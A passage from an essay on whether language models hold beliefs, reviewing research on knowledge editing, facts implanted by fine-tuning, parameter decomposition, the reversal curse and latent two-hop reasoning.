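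A question about who owns Beats Music therefore also puts a lot of other information about the company into the activations, and the answer doesn't need most of it. This is another case where a belief's presence in the activations can't be enough to make it occurrent.

### The dentist and the lawyer

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argue that feed-forward weights don't store knowledge. They took the method used to find "knowledge neurons" for facts and applied it to grammar in BERT. They found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the second made plural words less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, probably because that word usually comes before a plural, although English also allows "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron reflects which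 words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Switching off such neurons changed the model's choice between a grammatical and an ungrammatical form in at most 5.2 per cent of cases. Earlier tests of the method on facts had achieved the intended change in between 1.66 and 47.86 per cent of cases.

In tests by Niu and colleagues, ROME changed the target answer in 96 to 100 per cent of cases, but the changes were often narrow. They edited GPT-2 XL to complete "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer" instead of "dentist", but the edited model still answered "dentist" when "tooth pain" or "odontalgia" replaced "toothache". After another edit, the model gave Rome as the capital of Canada but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Niu and colleagues argue that the weights store "token expression patterns", which can often be described in linguistic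 terms but don't amount to knowledge.

The grammar experiments don't establish this. Even if the same kind of weights hold both grammar and facts, that doesn't show they hold neither. The Canadian example is also weak, since a model may store ordinary facts in one direction only. The toothache example is more troubling, because someone who understood the edited claim would apply it to tooth pain. But the model may have had no common store for "toothache" and "tooth pain", as in the network that memorised each prompt about the Eiffel Tower separately. Or it may have had one that the edit missed, because the edit's key came only from the word "toothache". We can't tell which from a failed edit, but an edit that spreads is evidence of a common cause.

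### What follows from an edited fact

Budding reports that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin wrote that the walk there passes the Brandenburg Gate. This single example doesn't show how often edits have such effects.

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, proposed measuring whether an edit changes the answers that depend on it and leaves the others alone. If an edit changes whether a model accepts "A viper is a vertebrate", its answer to "A viper has a brain" should change accordingly, but its answer to "A viper is venomous" should stay the same. Even before any edit, their models of about 100 million weights gave the same answer to paraphrases less than 70 per cent of the time and had mixed results on implications. The researchers also graphed which answers changed when they updated another, and found many connections that made no sense.

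Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a larger test with about 5,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Ripple effects are their term for the changes that should follow from an edit. One edit adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince.

| Criterion | What should hold after the edit | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is a sibling of Carminowe | Consequence |
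| Compositionality I | Carminowe's profession is among the professions of Prince's siblings | Consequence |
| Compositionality II | Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince | Consequence |
| Subject aliasing | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince under his full name | Same fact, other name |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | Isolation |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person | Isolation |

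They applied three editing methods to five models. The methods could change the edited fact but did poorly on most of these criteria. Larger models handled ripple effects better, and edits to well-known subjects caused more logical errors, perhaps because a model stores more facts about them that need to change. Niu and colleagues also cite a test in which edits succeeded on about 90 per cent of paraphrases but only about 50 per cent of questions that required a further step. For example, after an edit changed Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should place his studies in Boston instead of Dublin. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that performance falls as the number of intermediate steps rises and that edited models do worst on two-step questions like those in the compositionality rows. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead describes logical generalisation as the hardest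 category.

A model might fail these questions because the edit was shallow, or because it can't combine facts from its weights even when nobody has edited them. Cohen and colleagues also tested the same models with their weights unchanged and the new fact in the prompt. This method scored best, although it still made many mistakes, so at least some of the failures were due to the fact being in the weights rather than in the prompt. Attention can retrieve a sentence in the prompt for whatever question comes next, whereas an edited association helps only if the question produces an activation close to the edited key.

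These edits mostly fail the consequence test. The failures support Ramsey's talk of mere dispositions for the edited associations, but they are weaker evidence about facts that a model learned from thousands of texts.

### Facts implanted by training on documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning is closer to how models ordinarily learn than calculating a change to one matrix is. Researchers use a language model to write many documents that take a chosen fact for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages, and then train the target model to predict their text.

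*Believe It or Not* (2025) tests how deeply models believe implanted facts by checking whether a fact affects answers to related questions, whether the model maintains it when challenged, and whether probes on the activations classify it with the model's genuine knowledge. ROME-style edits and plain prompting did poorly. Training on documents often implanted facts that behaved much like those learned normally, but facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile and distinguishable from genuine knowledge in the activations.

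The researchers also tested what makes the documents effective. They started with documents that contradicted the invented fact in places, mentioned it vaguely or contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and asked Claude to improve one feature at a time. Making the documents agree with one another and state the fact more directly helped substantially, while making them more realistic helped much less. Replacing the people and institutions with famous or invented ones, or removing every sign of authority, made little difference.

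People who learn a surprising fact normally care whether it came from a respected institution or an anonymous page. If training gives such cues so little weight, it is a strange way to acquire a belief, even when the result later behaves like one. Models might learn ordinary facts in a similar way, in which case the same worry applies to what they know about, say, Paris.

Training on documents also differs from prompting when someone argues with the model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact with models trained on 200 to 500 documents per fact while the fact was stated in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. The second method is meant to teach models to treat facts in the system prompt as true. It worked better than prompting a copy without this training, but these models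 gave way under repeated push-back, and those trained on 10,000 documents held out better.

The studies measure different things, which may explain why a fact in the prompt did better than one in the weights in the work on ripple effects, but worse here. A fact in the prompt is easy to combine with other information, but the user's objections are in the same text and can weaken its influence. A fact learned from a thousand training documents may shape the answer whatever the user argues. Methods for putting a fact in the weights also differ greatly, from editing one matrix to training on thousands of texts.

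Implanted facts do best on the consequence test. But if the documents about an invented event also describe its effects, the model may have learned those effects directly instead of inferring them from the event. Only consequences that the documents leave out can show that the model combines the implanted fact with other knowledge. These experiments also don't locate the fact in particular weights, since training can spread it over any of the weights it is allowed to change.

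### Dividing up the weights themselves

All these methods start from a fact chosen in advance. Parameter decomposition, which Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed in "Interpretability in Parameter Space" (2025), instead starts from the weights and tries to divide them into meaningful pieces. The pieces must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. Sparse autoencoders do something similar for activations, but their directions describe what the network computes on a given text, while pieces of the weights would describe the mechanisms that compute it.

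The four numbers of the two-fact matrix gave no reason to prefer one division into pairings over another, but requiring few pieces per input does. Write the matrix as the sum of these two:

| Piece | Row 1 | Row 2 | Output for France | Output for Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.16, −0.87) | (0.12, −0.09) | (1.16, 0.12) | (0, 0) |
| B | (0, 1.35) | (0, −0.55) | (0, 0) | (1.08, −0.44) |

A question about France needs only piece A, and one about Japan needs only piece B. Deleting A therefore removes the answer about France and leaves the output for Japan unchanged, whereas deleting the original pairing of France and Paris changed Japan's score for Paris. Piece A reproduces the matrix's output for France, including the interference that mixes some of Tokyo into Paris, so it differs from the pairing we originally stored.

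So A passes both the location and isolation tests, which none of the edits to language models clearly does. But the matrix has only two facts and two input dimensions. With 1,000 input dimensions, at most 1,000 pieces could each produce an output for one input and zero for all the others, whereas the best such matrix can store about 46,000 associations. Facts beyond the first thousand would have to overlap, unless the nonlinear step before the matrix kept them apart.

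Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey made the method more stable in "Stochastic Parameter Decomposition" (2025), which divides each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and learns how much each piece matters for each input. In both papers, the approach recovered the known mechanisms of small test networks. To apply it to a stored fact in a language model, researchers would need to find a piece that the model uses for every wording of the fact, delete it without disturbing other facts, and check that plans and inferences that depend on the fact also change.

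## Facts that can be recalled in one direction only

ROME's edits changed what a model said about a subject but left the reverse statement as it was. Ordinary training often has the same limit. A model that has learned from sentences of the form "A is B" may fail to produce A when given B. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure. Its example is a model that has read that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space, but can't say who the first woman in space was. This is one of the easiest consequence tests, because the answer follows from the stored fact in one step and needs no other knowledge.

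### Invented celebrities and real ones

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", so that no model could have read about them. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each fact. Some facts always appeared with the name first and others with the description first. A third group appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts are reversible. The test questions used new wording. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from the largest model.

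| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50 per cent score is partly an artefact of exact matching, since a description is harder to match exactly than a name. In the reverse direction the model failed completely, assigning the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the set when given the description. The result was the same for GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion weights, for a Llama model, and with more than ten times as many documents. But GPT-3 models of every size reversed the fact at least 96 per cent of the time when the prompt contained the sentence stating it.

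The researchers also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It named a parent in 79 per cent of cases, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent and asked for a child, it named the celebrity in 33 per cent of cases. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. The 33 per cent covers only pairs that GPT-4 had got right in the other direction, and it counts one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. The real gap is therefore wider than the one between 79 and 33 per cent.

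The cause of the gap is less certain here, because the researchers didn't know in which order GPT-4's training texts stated these facts. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid giving out information about individuals, although Llama models without such training showed a gap too. The name of a celebrity's mother is also a poor cue, since few texts mention her and other people may share her name.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, and later of up to 5 million. Each biography began with the person's name and went on to details such as birth date, university and employer. They also trained the models to answer reverse questions, which gave details and asked for the name, about half of the people, then tested them on the other half. Accuracy was close to zero, even when the question supplied every detail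 and asked only for a first name. Giving each person five differently worded biographies didn't help. Accuracy rose only when the biographies put some details before the name, so that the question followed the order of the text.

GPT-4 showed a similar pattern, giving the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9 per cent of the time and the previous sentence 0.8 per cent of the time. Few people could do either, so the researchers also tested it on Chinese idioms and lines of poetry that they say many Chinese high-school graduates can complete from either end. GPT-4 had great difficulty with those as well.

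### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on Berglund's celebrities with putting the entire training set in the prompt. The model reversed the facts almost perfectly when they were in the prompt, but scored near zero after fine-tuning.

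That score is worse than guessing, which would have been right about a quarter of the time, since the researchers compared the probabilities of the right name and three wrong ones. Whatever the description, the fine-tuned model always gave the highest probability to names that it had learned to predict during training. It had learned which names tend to come at the end of a sentence, and Daphne Barrington's name had never appeared there in training.

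The gap was smaller in other material. With nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", reading the facts in context helped less. Another test used a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words in place of the nouns, adjectives and verbs. Models fine-tuned on short articles about this hierarchy reversed some facts at better than chance, though reading the articles in context still worked better. Other facts in the articles may have helped with the reversal. Training on "birds include eagles" doesn't teach a model to go from eagles to birds, but training on "eagles have wings" may lead it to associate eagles with birds.

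As with edited facts, much of the advantage of having the fact in the prompt probably comes from attention. Attention can match the film in the question with the film in the sentence about Daphne Barrington and retrieve the name beside it, whether the name or the film came first. To recall the name from its weights, the model needs an association that leads from the film to the name.

### A matrix that works one way

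A small matrix shows how a fact can be stored and still be unavailable from one end. The earlier two-fact matrix won't do, because its countries and cities share two dimensions. Given Paris, it happens to return a vector that scores higher for France than for Japan, but only because of the numbers chosen for the example. So let France, Japan, Paris and Tokyo be four unit vectors at right angles, (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Storing each capital with its country gives this matrix, with a column for each input and a row for each output:

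| | France in | Japan in | Paris in | Tokyo in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **France out** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Japan out** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Paris out** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Tokyo out** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the matrix by one of the four vectors gives that vector's column. France gives (0, 0, 1, 0), which is Paris, but Paris gives (0, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying the transpose, which is the matrix with its rows and columns swapped, by Paris gives (1, 0, 0, 0), which is France. The transpose contains the same sixteen numbers, so the matrix holds the information needed to get from Paris to France. But a forward pass multiplies by the matrix and never by its transpose. On Kirsh's scale, the reverse fact is therefore not explicit at all for the model, though it is quite explicit for a programmer who can open the file and transpose the matrix.

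We can also answer the reverse question without the transpose by sending each country through the matrix and checking which one produces Paris. France scores 1 and Japan scores 0, the same scores the transpose would give. This works only if something supplies the countries to try.

Training on "The capital of France is Paris" changes only France's column of the matrix, because each correction pairs an error with the input that produced it, and the input here is France. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version for a simplified model in which one matrix Θ scores every possible next token. If x is token i and y is token j, the score for y after x is Θ(i, j), and the score for x after y is Θ(j, i). Training on x followed by y raises Θ(i, j) but not Θ(j, i). They prove that even when the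 model also trains on many other pairs in both orders, its error on the training pairs can become as small as we like while its error on the one untrained reversal stays large. They apply the same analysis to chains of facts.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) contains a similar theorem about a weight matrix in attention. The block that would hold the reverse facts, the upper right one in the table above, stays at zero, so the right answer scores no higher than the wrong ones, much as Berglund and colleagues found for the invented names.

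### What training fails to teach

The simplest explanation is the order of words in the training text. Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update on "A is B" changes the model's representation of A to include information about B, because that helps to predict B. It would also make sense to add information about A to the representation of B, but nothing in that training step rewards it.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, put the blame on the training objective, next-token prediction. For any two tokens, probability theory requires that

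p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) · p(x₁ | x₂)

Left-to-right training teaches a model to predict later text from earlier text but not the reverse, so the model can learn a fact in one direction only. In tests on made-up pairs of keys and values, this training gave 100 per cent accuracy from key to value and 0 per cent from value to key. Adding a copy of each text with its tokens in reverse order didn't help, because this also reverses names that are several tokens long. Hiding a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and training the model to fill them in gave 100 per cent in both directions. On Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, this method raised accuracy in naming a person from a birth date from 0 to 68 per cent. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also points to the training objective as a cause, since GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, reached about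 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored 0.

Filling in blanks is not enough by itself, though. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models this way but never blanked out the name. Reversal accuracy fell to zero on every dataset where they could run the test. When names were blanked out too, accuracy on Berglund's celebrities had been 86.4 per cent for BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, and 45 per cent for Gemma 3, a left-to-right model that first saw each sentence with blanks. So the model has to practise predicting Daphne Barrington from her film, even if the training sentence gives her name first.

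Coda-Forno and colleagues also asked whether a model that passes the reversal test stores one fact or two. They compared the model's activations when it answers "A is …" with its activations when it answers the reverse question, and the two were far apart. They also used a probe to look for a consistent step from a fact to its reverse, and it didn't find one. In Gemma, the difference between a fact and its reverse looked like the difference between that fact and an unrelated one. They take this to suggest two separate entries, but note that a linear probe could miss a more complicated link. The two questions also have different answers, so their activations would differ somewhat even if both drew on the same weights.

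Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, ask why models that read many reversible facts in both orders don't learn the general rule and apply it to new facts. They gave each person and relation in an artificial world its own adjustable vector instead of a name spelled in tokens. Standard transformers then learned the rule, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98 on reversals they had never seen. This measure is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. When the researchers attached two-token names to the same people, accuracy dropped to 0.0 per cent.

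Wang and Sun suspect that the model fails to bind two representations of the same person, one formed in the lower layers when it reads the name and one formed in the upper layers when it is about to produce the name. They also suspect that people with similar names activate the same units, so an update about one alters the other. Whatever the cause, the experiment shows that left-to-right transformers can learn to recall facts in reverse. This is consistent with the theorem of Zhu and colleagues because their simplified model keeps each token's vector fixed, whereas Wang and Sun's networks could adjust the vectors until those for reading and predicting a person matched.

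The explanations therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. The training objective explains why a sentence teaches a fact in only one direction, and the failure to bind explains why training on other sentences doesn't teach the reverse.

### Fixes, and relations that should not reverse

Most fixes add the missing direction to the training data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train a model on every text both forwards and backwards, but keep the words within each name in their normal order. Lampinen and colleagues use the fact that models can infer reversals and other consequences well from documents in context. They have the model write out these inferences from its training documents, then train it on what it wrote. The fine-tuned model did about as well as one with the facts in its prompt, and sometimes better.

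Wang and Sun instead change the model so that it predicts a vector for the next person or thing rather than the next token. This model learned to reverse facts without extra data, but they had to know in advance where in the network those vectors would form. In deeper versions, performance fell to near zero once 20 people shared each first or last name. A special memory layer helped, but only because every full name in their data belonged to exactly one person.

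Reversing every fact would create new errors, because Alice liking Bob doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with one-way relations among three items. A model trained on unmarked reversed text drew the wrong inference 44 per cent of the time, and marking the reversed text brought the errors down to zero. Adding the transpose to the toy matrix would let Paris retrieve France without disturbing anything else, but if the matrix stored whom each person likes, the same change would make Bob retrieve Alice. Storing a fact in one direction is safer until the model has learned which relations reverse.

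### Newer models

Larger and more recent models still do worse on reverse questions, but the gap is now much smaller for well-documented facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They took the facts that each model could complete in the original passage and asked about them in both directions. Twelve of the models did worse on the reverse questions. GPT-5 answered 82.9 per cent of the direct questions and 74 per cent of the reverse ones.

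This doesn't show that GPT-5 has learned to reverse facts. The researchers called a question direct if it followed the order of one Wikipedia page, but other pages in the training data may well give the same fact the other way round. Models still fail to reverse facts when researchers control the training data. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained Gemma 3, a 2025 model, from left to right on new facts and found accuracy near zero on reversed questions.

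When the researchers offered four answers to choose from, nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. The matrix suggests another explanation. Given a list of answers, a model can go from each one to what it knows about it and see which fits, using only the forward direction. Lampinen's fine-tuned model failed even with four possible names, but those names weren't in its prompt. That test only compared how probable each name was as a continuation, so the model had no candidates to start from. The two studies differ in other ways too, and nobody has run both versions of the test on the same newly learned facts.

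GPT-5 also did better when it could reason before answering. It gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Reasoning may help for the same reason that a list of answers does, if the model proposes candidates and checks them. Similarly, when Allen-Zhu and Li asked GPT-4 for the Bible verse before a given one, it wrote down the given verse's number, subtracted one, and recalled the verse with that number. This works because Bible texts online give the number both before and after the verse. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to other important documents.

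### Does one-way recall mean no belief?

A model's failure to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son doesn't by itself show that it lacks the belief that she is Tom Cruise's mother, since people have similar trouble recalling things they believe. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and to find the letter before Q, many start a few letters earlier and recite forwards. Nobody takes this as evidence that they don't believe P comes before Q. A student of German may understand "Schmetterling" at once but be unable to recall it when asked for the German word for butterfly. Psychologists have long found backward recall harder than forward recall, and some think the two use different mechanisms, though Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as stark as the one they found in language models.

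We credit the student with the belief because other cues can bring it out. If someone asks whether the word is "Schmetterling", the student says yes and can then use the answer. So we can conclude little from one question that a person or model fails until we have tried other cues. GPT-5 passes many of these further tests when given a list of answers or time to reason. There is less evidence either way for Berglund's fine-tuned GPT-3, because the researchers measured only its immediate answers and the probabilities behind them. These showed no trace of the reverse fact, but we don't know whether the model would have picked the right answer from a list of candidates.

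Someone who denies that the model has the belief can point to its performance in context. The same GPT-3 model can reverse a sentence it has just read, so it has the ability to reverse. If it believed the fact stored in its weights, it should reverse that fact too. It doesn't, so the stored fact looks cut off from inference, like Stich's subdoxastic states.

But if someone asks the model who Tom Cruise's mother is, its answer puts the fact into the text, where the model can reverse it. The stored fact is more like the character count that Claude used to break lines, which the right question could make available for other purposes. Before that question, the model has at most a belief that it can reach from Tom Cruise's name but not from his mother's name, Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

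If the model learns the reverse of a fact as a separate entry, the two can disagree. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, for example, the model may still answer "Paris" when asked which city has the Eiffel Tower. Davies's standard for tacit knowledge requires that the answers explained by a single fact have a common cause. Many models have a common cause for their answers to different wordings of a question in the same direction, since Berglund's models answered new wordings correctly, but the evidence so far suggests that they lack one for the two directions.

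## Combining two stored facts without writing out the steps

Reversing a fact takes only that fact, but many inferences take two. Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" requires knowing that John Lennon performed the song and that his wife was Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call Lennon the bridge entity, because he links the two facts. The question itself never names him.

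Language models do much better on two-hop questions when they can use chain-of-thought reasoning, which means writing out the steps, for example "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon, whose spouse is Yoko Ono". A model that has to answer immediately must combine the facts in its activations, which is called latent reasoning. So two-hop questions apply the consequence test to unedited facts.

### Why one forward pass may not be enough

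Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, describe how a model completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" when it succeeds:

1. In the early layers, at the last token of "Imagine", the model works out that the phrase refers to John Lennon.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries information about Lennon to the last position in the text.
3. In the later layers, the model retrieves Lennon's spouse and predicts "Yoko Ono".

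The weights that connect Lennon with Ono must therefore be in later layers than those that identify Lennon. Each layer has its own weights, and a forward pass goes through each layer once. If the connection is stored only in earlier layers, the model can't use it after identifying Lennon. The same model can still say who John Lennon's spouse was, because that question contains his name.

To see the problem, suppose a network has two layers, one that retrieves a performer when a question asks for one and another that retrieves a spouse when a question asks for one.

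| Where the facts are | Performer of "Imagine" | Spouse of John Lennon | Spouse of the performer of "Imagine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performers in layer 1, spouses in layer 2 | Lennon | Ono | Ono |
| Spouses in layer 1, performers in layer 2 | Lennon | Ono | Lennon |

In the bottom row, layer 1 finds no spouse for a song and adds nothing. Layer 2 then finds Lennon, but no later layer remains to look up his wife. Both networks answer every one-hop question correctly, so testing the facts one at a time doesn't distinguish them.

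A model could avoid the problem by storing each fact in both early and late layers, which uses up capacity. It could also associate "Imagine" directly with Yoko Ono, since many texts about the song mention her, and answer correctly without reasoning about Lennon. To exclude such cases, Biran and colleagues dropped questions that a model could still answer with part missing, for example when shortened to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

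### Looking for the bridge in the activations

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for both steps in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. One of their 45,595 prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. For the first step, they checked whether the activations pointed to his name more strongly for "Superstition" than for another song, such as "Thriller", which they did in about 70 per cent of cases. For the second, they adjusted the activations to point to Wonder more strongly and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in 60 per cent of cases.

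Chance would give 50 per cent on each test and 25 per cent on both together. Both effects occurred together in about 40 per cent of cases, so the average evidence for the whole route is modest. The evidence was much stronger for up to 23 per cent of question types, where both effects occurred in over 80 per cent of cases. Larger models were better at finding the bridge but no better at using it.

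Biran and colleagues compared questions that six models answered correctly with questions they got wrong despite answering each half correctly on its own. To read the activations, they inserted a vector from one forward pass into another prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector represents. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity, such as Lennon, was readable in 46 per cent of both the successes and the failures, but it first appeared at layer 8.9 on average in the successes and 11.9 in the failures.

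They then tested whether the model gave wrong answers because it ran out of layers. They took an activation vector from a later layer, put it back at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the forward pass continue from there. This let the model use the weights of the layers in between a second time. Depending on the model and the position, between 32 and 66 per cent of the wrong answers became right for at least one choice of layers.

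These figures are upper limits, because the researchers counted a success if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and some might produce the right answer by luck. Nobody could use the method to answer a new question without knowing which pair to choose. But the result fits the layer-order explanation, since the missing fact was often in the weights and the model could retrieve it on a second attempt.

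Longer chains fit this account less well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions with up to four hops. When Llama 3 8B answered four-hop questions correctly, the final answer became readable at the last position at about layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's position only at about layer 5.6. A model working strictly hop by hop couldn't find the answer before the bridge. Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many related things at once and that attention in later layers selects among them. A direct association between words in the question and the answer could also produce this order. Liu and colleagues found no reversal for two-hop questions, so the three steps above remain a reasonable account of how models answer them.

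### Small networks trained for a very long time

Researchers can more easily find out what a network has stored if they control everything it learns. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers on random facts about invented entities. One experiment used 2,000 entities, each with 20 facts linking it to others. The training data contained every individual fact and many of the two-hop consequences, which follow from combining two facts. For 5 per cent of the facts, the researchers left out every consequence.

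The network got over 99 per cent of its training examples right after about 14,000 steps. At that point it correctly answered at most 9.2 per cent of new two-hop questions, even when both facts had appeared in other two-hop examples. Training for around 50 times as long brought accuracy close to 100 per cent on questions where both facts had appeared in this way. Such improvement long after a network has fitted its training data is called grokking. But even after 2 million steps, the network had not learned to combine facts it had seen only on their own.

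The lower layers found the bridge entity by layer 5, and the upper layers then retrieved the fact about that entity, so they needed their own copy of the facts. Training favoured storing a fact there only if it had been the outer step in some example. The 5 per cent of facts that had never been the outer step were therefore missing from the upper layers.

Wang and colleagues explain the late improvement by how much the network has to store. If the training data contains nine consequences for every fact, a network that memorises everything stores ten items per fact. A network that combines facts stores each one at most twice, once in the lower layers and once in the upper. Training includes a penalty on large weights, which in the long run favours the solution that stores less. As this explanation predicts, the networks improved sooner when there were more consequences per fact, whereas adding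 more entities at the same ratio made little difference.

The networks had no such trouble comparing two entities, such as determining which of two people is older. They succeeded even with facts that had not appeared in any training comparison. A network can retrieve both ages in the same layers because neither retrieval depends on the other. This supports the view that the difficulty comes from having to do one retrieval after another.

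*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), a later study of transformers that reuse the same weights in several layers, found that a network can go through the late improvement that comes with long training and still not use the combining mechanism to reason, and that it can acquire the mechanism without this improvement.

### Facts that a language model learns separately

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran a similar test on full-size language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. They invented 693 sets of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and wrote each question in 30 wordings. For 450 sets, the training data also contained the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with and without written steps, so the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, the training data contained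 only the single facts.

On those 243 sets, the models recalled the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer at once, they did no better than chance. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, the two models whose answer probabilities the researchers could measure, gave the right city no more probability than a random answer from the test set.

If layer order were the only obstacle and facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, so the models should have answered about half of the questions correctly. Balesni and colleagues also guaranteed the right order by training the marriage facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the birthplaces into higher ones, but the model still failed. Rewarding it for representing the bridge entity in layer 10 didn't help either, because it learned to do so for the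 training questions but not for new ones.

They suggest that the bridge has the wrong form. Learning that Russ is married to Hay trains the model to produce activations that make it output "Hay". Learning that Hay was born in Showing trains it to respond to the activations that arise when it reads "Hay". Nothing in the training makes these two sets of activations alike. Wang and Sun suspected a similar mismatch behind the reversal curse. In the toy network, this would be as if layer 1 found Lennon but wrote his name in a form that only the output step could use. The network would again answer "Lennon", even with its layers in the right order.

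The models did better when the related facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Success with shared documents may not reflect reasoning, because a model that reads about Russ, Hay and Showing together can learn to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ". When the facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't need to retrieve them from its weights.

The first version of this work, from 2024, was titled "The Two-Hop Curse", but the revised 2025 version reached a more mixed conclusion. Its most important test combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was Scala. They then asked questions such as who created her favourite language (Martin Odersky). Across 17 sets of such facts, the model correctly answered about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions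 without written steps. It recalled the real fact only about 65 per cent of the time, so it answered somewhat less than a third of the two-hop questions it could have.

No text could have connected Nadia with Odersky, so the model can't have memorised the answers. Balesni and colleagues concluded that models are "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning, and warned that experiments can make this ability look better or worse than it is. They couldn't explain why one real fact made such a difference. Perhaps Scala had appeared in so many training contexts that its associations respond to many different activations, whereas Hay had appeared in only a few templates.

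### Putting the bridge in a usable form

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested the idea about form by editing facts through fine-tuning, for example to make someone a citizen of Japan, and then asking for the head of state of that person's country of citizenship. The models could state the new citizenship but correctly answered only about 30 per cent of the two-hop questions. At the words describing the bridge, their activations were no closer to those for Japan than before the edit. Between 25 and 56 per cent of the wrong answers named the bridge itself, as the toy network does.

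Shi then replaced the activations at the bridge with those the unedited model produces when it reads "This is about Japan". In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28 per cent, depending on the editing method, to about 55 per cent. The model could therefore use its knowledge of Japan once the activations at the bridge matched those it normally produces for Japan. The replacement worked in the middle layers but not in late ones, so the bridge needs to have the right form before the late layers.

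He also added this goal to the training, so that a phrase like "the country of citizenship of" the person produces activations close to those for Japan. Qwen then answered 71 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 54 per cent on the same chains with its original facts. It did as well on questions whose wording for the bridge had never appeared in training. On Balesni's questions about fictional people and real things, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 17 to 49 per cent, compared with 67 per cent when the question named the real thing. A rival method, which adds worked examples of reasoning to the training data, barely changed accuracy on the two-hop questions.

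This result comes from a single-author preprint and may not have been replicated. If it holds up, many edits fail the consequence test because of how fine-tuning stores the new fact, not because the model can't reason with it.

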